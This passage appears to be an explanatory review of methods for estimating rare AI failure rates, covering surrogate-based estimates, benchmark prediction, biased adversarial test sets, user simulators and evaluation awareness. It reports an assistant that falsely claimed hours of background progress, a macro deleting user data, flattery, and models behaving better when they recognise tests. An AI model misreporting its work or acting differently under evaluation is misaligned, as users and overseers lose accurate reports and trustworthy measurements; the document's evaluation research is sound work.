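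The estimate depends heavily on the reference distribution, though, which RareTrap builds from the vocabulary of another model, called the surrogate. With one small surrogate for all ten open models, the probability of a runaway answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate moved some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, had a rate of 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with the small surrogate's. Neither is its true failure rate, because users don't type strings of 40 tokens chosen this way. Eshra and colleagues present the figures "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as controlled measures for comparing models.

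A recipe like this would be of little use in testing for flattery, which depends on a user who has made something and wants an opinion on it. Eshra and colleagues also describe OpenAI's Deployment Simulation (2026), which starts from contexts that resemble real use. Its rates are therefore easier to interpret, but they are less precise when a behaviour is very rare. Because the two methods have opposite weaknesses, a tester who needs to know how often a rare failure occurs in real use currently has to accept one of them.

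### ProEval's estimate of the average

Huang and colleagues address a different problem, which is how to estimate a target's average score on a benchmark without running all of it. Their estimate is the average of the statistical model's predictions for every question, including those the target hasn't answered:

$$\hat S_t=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mu_t(x_j)$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions and $\mu_t(x_j)$ is the predicted score on question $j$ after $t$ tests. This is Bayesian quadrature, which estimates an average by modelling the function being averaged. In the earlier example of the poem, the song and the tax return, the failure on the poem also raised the poem's own predicted score to 0.84, so a single test moved the estimated average of the three from 0.20 to 0.61.

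The table shows errors in the estimated failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, with tests on 1% of each benchmark.

| Source of the predictions | Range of errors, in percentage points | Benchmarks with a smaller error than random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (random sampling) | 4.0 to 10.8 | – |
| Other models' results on the same questions | 0.2 to 6.7 | 9 of 9 |
| Embeddings tuned on past results | 1.7 to 25.3 | 4 of 9 |
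| Ordinary embeddings | 1.8 to 17.8 | 2 of 9 |

ProEval reports needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples to come within one percentage point of the true failure rate on four benchmarks. The savings are largest when other models have already answered the same questions, and one or two tests are then often enough. These figures count the smallest number of tests that gets the error that low, but a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when they have run enough tests. For newly written prompts, the rows for embeddings are the better guide.

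Attaching the target's reasoning to the question's text before embedding them lowered the error on three of seven benchmarks and raised it on four, including a rise from 8 to 27 points on legal questions. Embedding the question and the reasoning separately, then averaging the embeddings, lowered the error on six, though by only 0.1 points on one of them. Both methods require running the target on each question to get its reasoning, so they avoid only the scoring step.

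The predictions also go wrong when they come from models unlike the target. A badly chosen source model made the error up to 100 times larger. Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other to within one point, while some other pairings were off by more than ten. ProEval therefore groups models by their past results, uses only results from models in the target's group, and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three members. This rule is sensible, but new models that behave unlike their predecessors are the most likely to have no group, and they are the ones testers most want to measure.

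The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the past models and the target come from the same statistical family. The limit on the error is informative only when there are more past models than questions. Huang and colleagues had 16 models, and they rely on the measured errors instead. The method estimates a model's average over the benchmark, so even an accurate estimate shows how often the model fails in use only if the benchmark resembles that use.

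### Comparing models on tests that a loop wrote

A comparison between models is unfair to one of them if a loop chose the test prompts by searching for that model's failures. Suppose models A and B each flatter users on 100 of 1,000 possible prompts, and the two sets of prompts are unrelated. If a loop builds a test set from all of A's failures, A will fail 100% of the time on it and B about 10%, although the two models are equally prone to flattery.

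Researchers measured this effect before language models wrote many tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four sets of language questions and used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy ones. Filtering with a stronger model left questions that were harder for all the models. On one set, most models had scored 80% to 90%, and after filtering with the strongest model none scored above 45%. The model that did the filtering usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next, partly because their scores had bunched together.

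They found a similar pattern in questions that people wrote to fool a particular model, which did markedly worse than chance on them. The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the rankings depended on the most contested answers. The models were small and chose between fixed labels, so the effects may differ in size for current chatbots, but the reason for the bias still applies.

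Phang and colleagues suggest pooling several models when building the tests. In the example, a pool of A's and B's failures has about 190 prompts, and each model fails about 53% of them, which is fair to both. A third model, C, that has the same tendency to flatter but wasn't used to build the pool would fail only about 10% and look much safer. A pool is therefore fair only to the models used to build it, and a new model needs its own feedback loop before it is compared with the others.

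Another partial remedy is to test every model from the same starting points. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) used the same 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The auditor then adapts the conversation to each model, so no model faces tests written for another, but the scores also reflect how well the auditor handles each model. Developers can also exchange tests, as Anthropic (2025) and OpenAI did when they ran their internal alignment evaluations on each other's public models.

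The results also depend on how strong the search is. *BLOOM-WILT* adds a stronger search to Bloom, and on one model it raised the average presence of a harmful behaviour from 51% to 100%. The model hadn't changed, so neither figure is its failure rate. The stronger search also overturned some earlier safety rankings, presumably because some models that had looked safe were just harder for the weaker search to provoke. In a summer 2026 study of misbehaving agents, Anthropic (2026) calls its frequency estimates rough because the search was looking for failures and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to the models they were working with.

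### How close are generated prompts to real use?

Any correction to a failure rate needs a reference distribution, and testers often use a language model to imitate users because they lack real conversations. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, measured how well 24 such simulators imitate users. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had each simulator pursue the same goals with a fixed assistant. A model then described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters.

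The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated mixes of clusters, where 0 means the mixes are identical. As a baseline, the team compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
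| UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators were about nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other in coding conversations, and about 20 times as far in writing conversations. UserLM-8b's training data overlapped with the test conversations, so its writing score may overstate how realistic it is. A mix of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator was alone.

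The simulators came fairly close to the way people make requests and give background, but their style of communication was less realistic. This makes them less suited to a flattery test, because a user's nerves or pride show up mostly in style. The simulators were also given real goals, so a generator that invents its goals could easily be further from real use, especially after several rounds of selection for failures.

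*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary queries that lead a model to break its character specification, because optimised prompts are often ones that real users are unlikely to write. Categories also suit the reweighting described above, because a developer with access to logs can count how many conversations fall into one, such as a nervous person sharing creative work, while nobody can say how often users send one exact prompt.

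Developers can also start from the logs. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a review at OpenAI in which judge models look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, then work out whether the assistant was to blame. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and reported false progress for hours. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of the user's data.

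A generator could start from these cases, which few testers would have thought of in advance. But the review selects its cases too, and a ratio of two to one doesn't give a failure rate. Its signal is also poorly suited to detecting flattery. A user whose clumsy poem gets lavish praise will probably leave happy, so the search is likely to miss that conversation.

Another option is to replay real conversations to new models, as Stanford SPIRALS does in DelusionEval. It takes sections of users' transcripts and prompts each model with successive parts of the original context. All the models tested showed delusional and sycophantic behaviours less often than appeared in the original transcripts, though none was free of them overall. Every model gets the same realistic input, which solves much of the fairness problem, but the user's messages are fixed, so they can't respond to what the new model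 says.

### When the target recognises a test

Reweighting corrects for which prompts a loop tests, but not for a target that answers differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a target flatters 10% of real users, recognises 60% of tests and never flatters in those. The measured rate would be 4%, even if the prompts matched real use in every other way.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a paper highlighted in the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), measured whether models can detect an evaluation and identify its purpose. The digest warns that a model with this ability could behave better in tests than in deployment. Anthropic's summer 2026 study also found signs that models recognised its scenarios as tests. A model may recognise a test without changing its answers, so the size of any effect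 has to be measured for each behaviour.

A feedback loop makes it harder to predict how the failure rate changes when the target can notice tests. If the target behaves well whenever it notices a test, only prompts it takes for real use will make it fail, and the loop will drift towards realistic prompts. If the generator is also rewarded for novelty, its prompts may become strange enough for the target to notice the test, and the failure rate could fall for that reason alone.

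A tester can measure how obvious signs of a test affect the target by using matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same poem and the same request for an opinion, but one has signs of a test, such as a placeholder name and an unusually tidy set-up, and the other has the clutter of a real message. If the target flatters the user in response to 10% of the realistic prompts and 4% of the tidy ones, the tidy tests understate how often it flatters users. If the two rates are equal, those signs are not changing the target's behaviour, though it may still be reacting to other signs in both versions.
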